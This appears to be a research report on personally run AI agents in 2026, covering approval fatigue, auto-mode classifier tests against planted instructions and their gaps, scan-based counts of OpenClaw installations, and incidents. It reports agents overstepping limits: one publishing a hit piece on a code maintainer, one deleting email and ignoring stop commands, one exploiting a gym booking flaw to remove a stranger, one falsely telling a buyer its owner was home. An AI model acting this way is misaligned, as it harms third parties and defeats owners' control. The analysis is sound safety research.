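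By August, Anthropic was arguing that few people watch their agents closely. It had reported in the earlier article that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates alone don't prove inattention. In the worked example, only one request in 1,000 is harmful, so an owner who read everything perfectly would still approve 99.9 per cent. The rise could mean that users were reading less, that the models were proposing fewer bad actions, or that different people were still using manual approval. Anthropic also notes that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, against 3 per cent of individual requests. People evidently do read some things, although they may reject plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger.

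An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives more direct evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At the average rates, the owner in the worked example would let through 63 harmful requests a year and the classifier about eight.

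The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. They may have brought the habit with them, or cared less because the files weren't theirs. The experiment can't show whether people might be more careful with their own email or bank account. It also measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The classifier raised few false alarms in the earlier test, so it probably wasn't blocking everything, though the staff whose work Anthropic used may differ from ordinary users.

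Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which must be a small fraction of all sessions.

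### Outside tests of auto mode

Two outside groups tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and others it had kept back.

The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of planting instructions in material that the agent reads, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average. The model therefore mattered far more than the added check, as it did in Shan and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw.

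The test with no connection to Anthropic was much less favourable. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about managing servers and software in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that should have been blocked.

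The classifier did not review about 37 per cent of all the actions because they were edits to files inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command-line tool was missing, agents edited a file that recorded the state of the system, which had much the same effect as the command. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 per cent of the acceptable ones.

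Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the different workload. They deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so their rate would be far too high an estimate for everyday coding. But ambiguous requests may be common in personal use, since an owner texting an agent from a phone is unlikely to spell out what it may not touch. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April test, but its November documentation still exempts most edits in the working folder from review.

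In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm.

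Some details of auto mode matter more when nobody is watching. In the original version, an unattended run ended after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the software now stops only the blocked action and Claude keeps working. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which were one of the things that drew users in the February study back into the work. The classifier applies limits that an owner states in conversation, such as "don't push", but compaction can erase them, as in OpenClaw.

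### Owners who are not at the keyboard

All of Anthropic's figures come from one company and mostly from programmers using the tool interactively. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but those sessions were interactive too. Programmers can also test an agent's work before they release it, which nobody can do with an email the agent has already sent. Checking afterwards is therefore less useful for many of the things a personal agent does.

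The February study's closest evidence on persistent agents comes from its public API data. The researchers had Claude score about a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Routine system checks during heartbeats were among the most autonomous activities, averaging 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The tasks that people leave to agents on a timer seem to be mostly low in risk, at least when those agents call Claude. Overall, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

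A smaller experiment tested people from outside the software industry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people in the United States supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and others wrote their own rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that people's own rules blocked less overreach than either other method, and that participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. The researchers recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The session also took about 11 minutes, too short for people to form the habits they might develop over a month.

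Studies that use OpenClaw itself have similar limits. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students spent 25 to 30 minutes giving an OpenClaw agent five tasks on the researchers' machine, with invented documents and a test email account. Such a study can record how people feel about an agent while they use it, but not whether they would still open its messages after three weeks.

Reddit posts by OpenClaw users cover people's own agents over a longer time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* started with 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026, and used a language model to pick out and label 73,093 first-person accounts. The labels covered what mattered to the writer, such as reliability, cost or control, and whether the writer had got it. Most writers had when they described what the agent delivered, but most had not when they described supervising it.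 They had got what they wanted in 68 per cent of accounts about how well the agent did its tasks, 35 per cent of those about the burden on time or money, and 11 per cent of those about exposure to risk.

These posts suggest that supervising a persistent agent is often frustrating, which could lead owners to do less of it. They don't show how often owners checked their agents, and owners who have half forgotten their agents are probably less likely to post about them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that owners who get used to an agent's summaries may stop checking the steps behind them and lose track of what data the agent uses. That fits the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

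Measuring directly how closely owners watch their agents would require records of when they open the agents' transcripts and how long mistakes go unnoticed. Providers of hosted agents are best placed to collect these records. For self-hosted agents, researchers would have to ask the owners, and those who have stopped paying attention are the least likely to reply.

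## How many individually run agents are there?

Nobody has counted the agents that individuals run. OpenClaw is free and owners can install it without registering, so estimates have to start from what outsiders can see, such as control panels reachable from the public internet. Scans from February 2026 suggest that between 100,000 and 600,000 OpenClaw agents were running then, but that range depends on an untested assumption about how many agents the scans missed. Companies report much larger figures for hosted agents. By October, more than 10 million people had set up accounts for Meta's Muse.

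### Stars, downloads and registrations

Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub by May, but stars show interest in a program rather than use of it.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they include those by people who try a program once and delete it, and they rise with advertising. TecnoAndroid's *Meta Muse, 5 milioni di download in 22 giorni* reports that Muse passed five million downloads in the United States in about 22 days. On 16 September, when Meta increased its advertising, downloads rose 73 per cent in a day.

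Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January, and within days a misconfigured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 registered agents, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). But one owner can register many agents, and most agents may never have joined. The same survey reports "hundreds of thousands of active deployments" of OpenClaw within weeks of mass adoption in late 2025. Mass adoption may have started later. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz counts almost 1,000 installations reachable from the internet between 1 and 27 January, when the number was already growing quickly, and more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

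### What the scans counted

An internet scan contacts a large number of addresses and records the replies that look like OpenClaw. It finds only exposed instances, whose control panels anyone on the internet can reach. Most of these belong to owners who loosened the default settings or installed the program in a way that bypassed them. Owners often loosen the settings, as Cruz describes, so they can reach an agent on a cheap rented server from anywhere.

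Censys, a scanning company, searched for the title of the control panel's web page, and its count of OpenClaw instances grew from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Bitsight instead checked OpenClaw's default port (a numbered entry point on a computer) across the whole internet every day for nearly two weeks. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE reported on 9 February 2026 that the addresses were in 76 countries. SecurityScorecard's total later passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

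*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports 63,070 live OpenClaw instances on 31 March, based on Censys data. But *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000 from live checks at about the same time.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the panel's page title | Instances in Censys's data on that date | 21,639 |
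| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Daily sweep of the default port | Different instances seen on any of those days | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | Early February | Live scan of the internet | Instances, and the addresses hosting them | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, later total | February | Continuous scanning | Instances | Over 135,000 |
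| Censys data (CyberDesserts) | 31 March | Recognising the software from its replies | Instances that answered that day or the day before | 63,070 |
| Reports cited in *ASTELD* | Late March | "Live checks" | Internet-facing instances | Over 500,000 |

Part of the difference is real growth. Bitsight's daily count rose by 177 per cent between 27 and 28 January, so even identical scans a few days apart would have produced different counts.

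The counts also depend on the search method. Censys searched for panels titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, the program's two earlier names. The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before, so the search missed any panel that already had the new title. Bitsight's daily scan missed panels that owners had moved to another port. According to CyberDesserts, a scanner that counts programs only by the name they transmit can find a thousandth as many as one that recognises them by other signs.

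The scans also counted different things. In SecurityScorecard's scan, the number of instances was about 40 per cent higher than the number of addresses. Bitsight's figure covers everything it saw over 13 days, including instances that had already gone offline. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can inflate a total. It tracked exposed copies of Ollama, a program people use to run AI models on their own machines, and found that 26.4 per cent of the addresses appeared on only one day. Roughly 775 addresses appeared each day and 761 disappeared, so the number online stayed about level while the running total kept climbing. Some of the new addresses were probably old machines that had changed address.

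The apparent fall in exposed OpenClaw instances from 135,000 to 63,070 is hard to interpret. CyberDesserts treats it as a 53 per cent drop in six weeks, caused largely by owners closing their panels after security warnings. But the two figures come from different companies, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a total that had grown since the first day of scanning. If that total included instances that had gone offline, the real drop was smaller. CyberDesserts also notes that agents could still be running with the same permissions after their owners closed the panels.

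The eightfold gap between the two late-March figures also has no obvious explanation. Two articles give totals from a public "watchboard" of exposed instances. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) reports 250,586, and *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) reports 605,904, including 345,097 in China. Neither figure is dated, and the second article also promotes a company that hosts agents. If the watchboard keeps old entries, its totals would be far higher than the number of instances online.

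Not every exposed instance is a personal agent, either. Bitsight traced some to healthcare, finance and government networks. Others are decoys. Cruz quotes researchers who set one up on OpenClaw's port to see who would attack it. A widely shared map said to show OpenClaw instances actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Nobody appears to have published a scan of OpenClaw from the second half of 2026. *ASTELD*, published in August, still used the March figures.

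### How many were vulnerable

SecurityScorecard judged 63 per cent of the instances it observed to be vulnerable. It classed 12,812 as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on the machine from a distance. That is 32 per cent of the 40,214 instances, or 45 per cent of the 28,663 addresses. The company's article gives 35.4 per cent, probably because its dashboard refreshed every 15 minutes and the author checked it at a different time.

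The reports cited in *ASTELD* give more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances in late March, or about 3 per cent of 500,000. The two shares differ by a factor of ten, but the counts of exploitable instances are close, at roughly 13,000 and 15,000. This suggests that the estimates differ mainly in how many non-exploitable instances they include, although the scanners may also have looked for different flaws.

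An instance can be unsafe even if it has no recorded flaw. Censys found that most panels required a token, a kind of password, for access, but when Cruz tested his own installation, OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites scans that found more than 900 panels with no login. That would be about 4 per cent of Censys's total for 31 January, but nearly all of the 1,000 or so it had seen a week earlier, so the share depends heavily on the date of the scan.

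### An estimate of the total

Dividing the number of exposed agents by the share of all agents that are exposed gives an estimate of how many were running. SecurityScorecard's count of 28,663 addresses is a reasonable starting point because the company found its first 40,000 instances within a day, and counting addresses avoids counting one machine several times. If those addresses represented 30 per cent of all running installations, the total would be about 96,000, and if they represented 5 per cent, about 573,000.

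No one has measured the share of agents whose panels are exposed to the internet, so the 5 and 30 per cent figures are guesses. The default settings keep the panel private, which suggests a low share. Censys also noted that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare Tunnels, which gives remote access without exposing the panel directly, and that nobody had published a figure for how many. But many early users rented servers specifically to reach their agents from anywhere, which suggests a higher share.

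| Starting count | Total if 30% are exposed | Total if 15% are exposed | Total if 5% are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,663 addresses, February | 96,000 | 191,000 | 573,000 |
| 40,214 instances, February | 134,000 | 268,000 | 804,000 |
| 63,070 instances, 31 March | 210,000 | 420,000 | 1.3 million |
| 500,000 instances, late March | 1.7 million | 3.3 million | 10 million |

For any single scan, the estimated total depends most on the assumed share of agents that are exposed. Lowering that share from 30 to 5 per cent multiplies the total by six, while counting instances instead of addresses multiplies it by only 1.4. In late March the choice of scan matters slightly more, because the two scans' counts differ by a factor of eight.

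The 10 million in the bottom row is hard to believe. It would put OpenClaw level with Muse, a phone app with a large advertising budget, even though OpenClaw's own developer wrote that "most non-techies should not install this". So if there were 500,000 exposed instances, the exposed share was probably well above 5 per cent.

The exposed share also changes over time. If owners responded to the February warnings by closing their panels, the number of exposed instances could have fallen while the number of running agents rose. Applying February's share to a later scan would then underestimate the total. These totals exclude agents that run on other software, such as Hermes Agent or Nanobot, or programs that owners wrote themselves.

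### How many are barely watched

This report is mainly concerned with the smaller number of agents whose owners rarely check on them. If one owner in ten rarely checks, the low estimate of 96,000 agents includes about 9,600 of these. If nine in ten rarely check, the high estimate of 573,000 includes about 516,000. The high figure is now about 54 times the low one, compared with six times for all individually run agents, and the available evidence does little to narrow the range.

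How often Claude Code users approve actions automatically might indicate how many personal agents run with little supervision, but those users are mostly programmers at their keyboards. OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, but this is no better a guide, because an owner who keeps that setting may still read every message the agent sends.

Out-of-date software might be a sign of neglect, although an owner can use an agent every day without updating it. In the Ollama study, the most common version over the whole year was one released in 2024, which suggests that many owners set the program up and left it. Cruz found that the number of exposed OpenClaw instances under the project's old name, Moltbot, kept rising after the name changed. That increase suggests new installations, though, perhaps by people following old instructions.

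Leaving a control panel open to the internet is careless, but it doesn't necessarily mean the owner rarely supervises the agent. Many owners did it so that they could reach their agent from a phone, and they may check on it more than most.

A scan also can't show whether an agent is doing anything. If the owner's account with the model provider runs out of credit, the control panel may still load even though the agent can no longer act. Some of the agents that look most neglected may therefore be harmless until someone adds credit.

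### Hosted agents

Muse reached about 642,000 daily mobile users in the United States within 12 days of its launch on 8 September, according to an estimate in ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026). Some weeks later, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal Meta data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

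These figures measure different things, and the number of accounts is the least informative about how many agents are working. Zuckerberg also said around 25 per cent of users engaged with Muse daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That would be about 2.5 million people a day if he meant a quarter of all accounts, and fewer if he meant a quarter of active users.

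OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which released Grok Bot on 11 August, don't appear to have published user numbers for their agents. Both agents require a paid subscription, and OpenAI's Pro plan costs about 170 euros a month, according to TecnoAndroid. Muse is free up to a limit, so it probably has far more users than either.

Muse alone has probably added more personal agents than all the self-hosted ones combined, but a smaller share of its agents are probably unwatched. Its most common use is shopping, which people usually do while they are present, and someone who signs up and loses interest may never have given the agent any work. An OpenClaw agent wakes every half hour by default, even if its owner has lost interest.

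Muse's approval requests also limit what an unwatched agent can do, since a purchase or email should not go ahead if nobody answers.

Still, if just 1 per cent of Muse's 10 million accounts had an agent working with nobody checking, that would be 100,000 agents, more than the low estimate for all of OpenClaw. The Information's figures imply that about a million of Muse's weekly users didn't prompt it. Some may have been reading the results of work it had done on its own, but the figures don't show how many.

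### What would give a reliable number

Model providers could make the most accurate count, because most self-hosted agents call a provider's model every time they wake. Anthropic's February study already identified heartbeat checks in its data. A provider could count the accounts that make such calls day and night for a month, and record how long each goes without a message from a person. That would measure both the number of agents and how closely owners watch them, although an owner can send a message without checking the agent's work.

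This count would miss some agents. Owners can run a model on their own computer, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that agents also reach models through resellers, which offer many providers' models through one connection. A provider would see the reseller's traffic but might not be able to tell the agents behind it apart.

Software on the owner's computer can find agents that internet scans miss. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, the company can detect OpenClaw when a customer's machine looks up openclaw.ai. This works only for companies that buy the product, so it misses agents on home servers. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* looks for six kinds of evidence, including running programs, network connections and configuration folders. Claude Code left all six, but a short home-made agent left only two, so even a detector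 on the machine would probably undercount agents that people build themselves.

A simpler project would be to measure the exposed share. If researchers found 1,000 representative owners and a scan detected 120 of their agents, the exposed share would be 12 per cent. If the scan found 28,663 addresses in all, the total would be about 239,000. Allowing for chance in the sample, the range would be roughly 205,000 to 287,000, compared with 96,000 to 573,000 now. Finding the owners would be difficult. Volunteers from OpenClaw forums would be unusually keen, so the researchers would need a random sample of households. If one household in 500 ran an agent, they would have to contact half a million households to find 1,000 owners.

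## What have personal agents done against their owners' wishes?

Only a few of the agents that individuals ran in 2026 made the news for doing something their owners didn't want. One published an attack on a software volunteer, one deleted its owner's email, one sent hundreds of text messages, one removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and one gave out its owner's home address. The first case is by far the best documented because the person it harmed investigated it publicly.

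### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a plotting library. In February 2026, its open tasks included a possible small speed improvement labeled "Good first issue". A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted code for the task. According to Willison, the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested a link to OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the submission.

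In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave two reasons for rejecting the agent's change. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent more time writing it up and measuring the benefit than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on which computer ran the code, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a person either.

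The agent researched Shambaugh, then replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused him by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping". *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the attack to 11 February and notes that Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

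About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then had to retract an article about the affair that contained quotations from Shambaugh made up by an AI tool. Shambaugh thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he recognised that the writer was an agent and so didn't fear that an obsessive stranger was after him, and because he had time to write a detailed reply the same day.

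For days nobody claimed the agent, which went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He had good reason to think its owner might not know what it had done.

### What the owner said

The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the owner's account in a fourth post, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints. The owner described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't reach their personal data. Security guides advise this setup, but it protects only the owner, and the agent could still publish anything about other people.

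The owner also switched the agent between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing, and a provider searching its own records for harmful behaviour would have found only fragments.

The owner had told the agent to set up and manage its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its name, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. They also had it write a blog about its work, which they could read instead of receiving messages. The blog was therefore the owner's main way of supervising the agent, and the agent published the attack there.

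The owner described their involvement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said that after the agent reported the bad reaction, they only told it to act more professionally. In one sentence of the published statement, the owner claims to have told the agent what to say or how to respond, but that sentence contradicts the ones around it and is probably missing a "not".

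The agent's operator did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

The owner also supplied the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which differs from the one OpenClaw provides.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
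| Opinions | Have opinions | Have strong opinions, and "Don't stand down" when right |
| Asking for help | Be resourceful before asking | Much the same |
| Conduct in public | Keep private things private, and check before taking public actions nobody asked for | Don't be nasty or leak private information. "Everything else is fair game" |
| Changes to the file | The agent may edit it and should tell the user | The same |

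The most important difference may be that the file lacks the rule about checking before acting in public. It also has a line about always supporting free speech. The attack arguably broke the file's one rule against being nasty, but followed its advice not to let people "bully or intimidate" the agent. The owner may not have invented the file's instruction to have strong opinions, since OpenClaw's own "Molty prompt" includes a similar one.

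Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get past its safety training, and the file contains none. He quotes the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, which called it "a very tame configuration".

### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its owner's instruction or approval. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that no agent was involved and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand. These are his own judgements, and he was the target of the attack, but he set out his evidence for each.

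Much of the evidence that the agent acted autonomously comes from its GitHub activity, which Shambaugh analysed in his third post (also in the AI Incident Database). The account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The agent did broad research and produced posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have written them. The posts had obvious factual errors and a style typical of AI text. The owner's statement, by contrast, wanders, has spelling mistakes and uses a different kind of apostrophe.

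The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit someone trolling for attention. There was also little reason to expect the post to become famous, and the owner did eventually come forward. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no one was monitoring the blog.

The main reason to suspect that the owner directed the attack is that so little can be verified. The owner is anonymous and may have invented both the statement and the personality file. The only independent record is the activity on GitHub. The owner could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and showed that they could post to the blog themselves. They waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology. They also could have exploited the hype around OpenClaw. A cryptocurrency named after Rathbun appeared an hour or two after the story spread, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists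 created it.

He had two pieces of evidence that the attacker was a person posing as an agent. No attack like this had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people were behind 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents. It was unclear whether those people wrote the posts or only prompted agents to write them.

Most of the GitHub evidence counts more against the 5 per cent explanation than against the 20 per cent one, that the owner directed the attack. An agent can work for 59 hours on a schedule and still receive one message from its owner telling it to hit back. The evidence about motive and neglect helps separate an autonomous attack from a directed one, as does the owner's denial, but an owner who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. If the denial doubled Shambaugh's odds in favour of autonomy but deserves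 no weight, the ratio between the two explanations would fall from 75:20 to about 38:20. With the third explanation still at 5 per cent, autonomy would remain the best explanation at roughly 62 per cent, against 33 per cent for direction by the owner.

Shambaugh also divided the autonomous explanation in two. In one version, the owner wrote a combative personality file, and the attack predictably resulted from this carelessness. The spelling mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote those lines. In the other version, the agent itself gradually rewrote the file, influenced by what it came across online, including on Moltbook early on. Many of the lines read like AI text, and the owner didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line had entered the file. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two, though dated copies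 of the file could settle the question.

He also argues that it makes little difference to the rest of us whether the owner directed the attack, since harassment of this kind is now easy either way. That is true for the people attacked, but the owner's role does matter in judging whether the agent acted against its owner's wishes. Even if the agent acted on its own, the answer is mixed. The owner had told it to respond as it wanted, and later disapproved only mildly. In that case the agent did something nobody had asked for, but it didn't defy an order. Nor was it a rogue agent in the strict sense, because its owner could stop it and apparently did so when asked. The shutdown disproved an earlier comment from the agent's account, which had claimed that an owner can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

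A similar episode followed in March, when an agent named Tom wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it from contributing, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. This makes Rathbun's behaviour look less like a one-off. An agent that has a blog and instructions to write about its work will sometimes write about the people who rejected it.

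### A lost instruction and a flood of texts

The Rathbun agent's owner set almost no limits, but Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave her OpenClaw agent an explicit one. She wrote on X in February that she had asked it to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and take no action until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and reading it filled the model's context window and triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait for approval, and the agent started deleting emails.

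She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to its computer to shut it down. Of the five cases, this comes closest to a rogue agent, since for a few minutes the owner was watching, objected and couldn't stop it. The agent needed only the ability to delete email, which she had granted expecting it to ask her before using it. Her explanation is that compaction dropped the instruction, which fits how the software works.

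Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw at the end of January to send a news summary to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. Bloomberg Law reports that after he gave the agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and blamed its developers for releasing it too early.

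Boyd's agent had far more access than it needed, since emailing a news summary doesn't require permission to text anyone. At one message per half-hourly heartbeat, 500 messages would have taken more than ten days, and Bloomberg's article appeared on 4 February, so the agent must have sent them much faster. OpenClaw's defaults may have contributed, since heartbeat messages still went to the last contact at the time, but that is a guess. The case looks more like a software fault than a decision by the model.

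### The gym waiting list

On 10 August, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an OpenClaw agent had exploited a flaw in a gym's booking software. According to Men's Fitness, the agent's owner, Andrew Bird, is head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* sets out the exchange step by step.

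1. Bird asked the agent to book him into a popular morning class. A few minutes later it reported a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.
2. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.
3. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, the cancellation had gone through, and Bird was now third.
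4. He told it to undo the change. It replied that it could not put the person back.
5. He had it write an email telling the software company about the flaw. It sent the draft to him on WhatsApp.

Bird had asked whether it was possible to remove another member from the queue, and the agent found out by removing one. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent had no way to reverse the change and later admitted it should have tested the move first. The removed member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, behind Bird.

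The agent could send requests to the booking system on Bird's behalf, which any agent that books classes must be able to do. The website showed members the limits, but the system underneath did not enforce them. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6, did best in Shan and colleagues' tests, but those tests involved someone trying to misuse the agent. Bird's agent was carrying out its owner's request, and a model that is good at refusing attackers may be no better at noticing when a legitimate task has started to harm someone else.

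"Against the owner's wishes" fits this case only partly. Bird objected to the removal of the other member, but he had asked about jumping the queue, and it is hard to see how the agent could have moved him to the top fairly. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian government's cyber security agency, says the agent achieved what the user requested in a way he had not explicitly approved. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a much looser standard, saying agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly include. Nearly every useful agent would meet that standard, because people use agents to avoid spelling out each action.

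There is less evidence than the coverage suggests, because nearly all the reports, including the government notice published a day later, repeat ABC's account. They also disagree on details, such as whether the agent found a way to book weeks or months ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent offered early bookings, while IBTimes UK reports that it secured them. IBTimes UK also puts Bird first in the queue, although the agent's quoted message put him third. The gym's software company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*.

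The security researcher Bruce Schneier treated the case as real, and wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) that he had long used this kind of behaviour as a hypothetical example in his talks. Some of his readers were more sceptical. One pointed out that the story came from someone with a financial interest in making AI look capable, and another asked why Bird was alarmed when he had asked to move up. Neither objection shows that the story is false, and Bird had something to lose by telling it, since it described his agent breaking into a business's system. But the account relies on Bird's word and his agent's messages, and nobody else involved has confirmed it.

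Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the gym hack Australia's first known autonomous AI hack and set it beside a run of similar disclosures from AI laboratories. IBTimes UK separates the gym case from those tests because the gym never agreed to take part, but neither had Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into during a test in July. The more important difference is that OpenAI had a security team and detailed records to investigate what happened, while the gym case has one owner's chat history.

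### The keyboard sale

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto video creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment, hoping to avoid some bargaining over a computer keyboard. Within a day, a stranger had come to his home late at night to collect the keyboard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

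Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the account of the buyer, whom the Guardian identified as Usman. He asked on a Saturday whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. They agreed a price, and he received the address. A few hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about it. Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later he got an apology claiming that the seller had been "tied up". Robb's own first message to him came a day later.

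Robb found out when Muse told him afterwards. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the messages, in which Muse described the "I'm here" reply as automatic and suggested that it stop claiming he was home when it couldn't verify that. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

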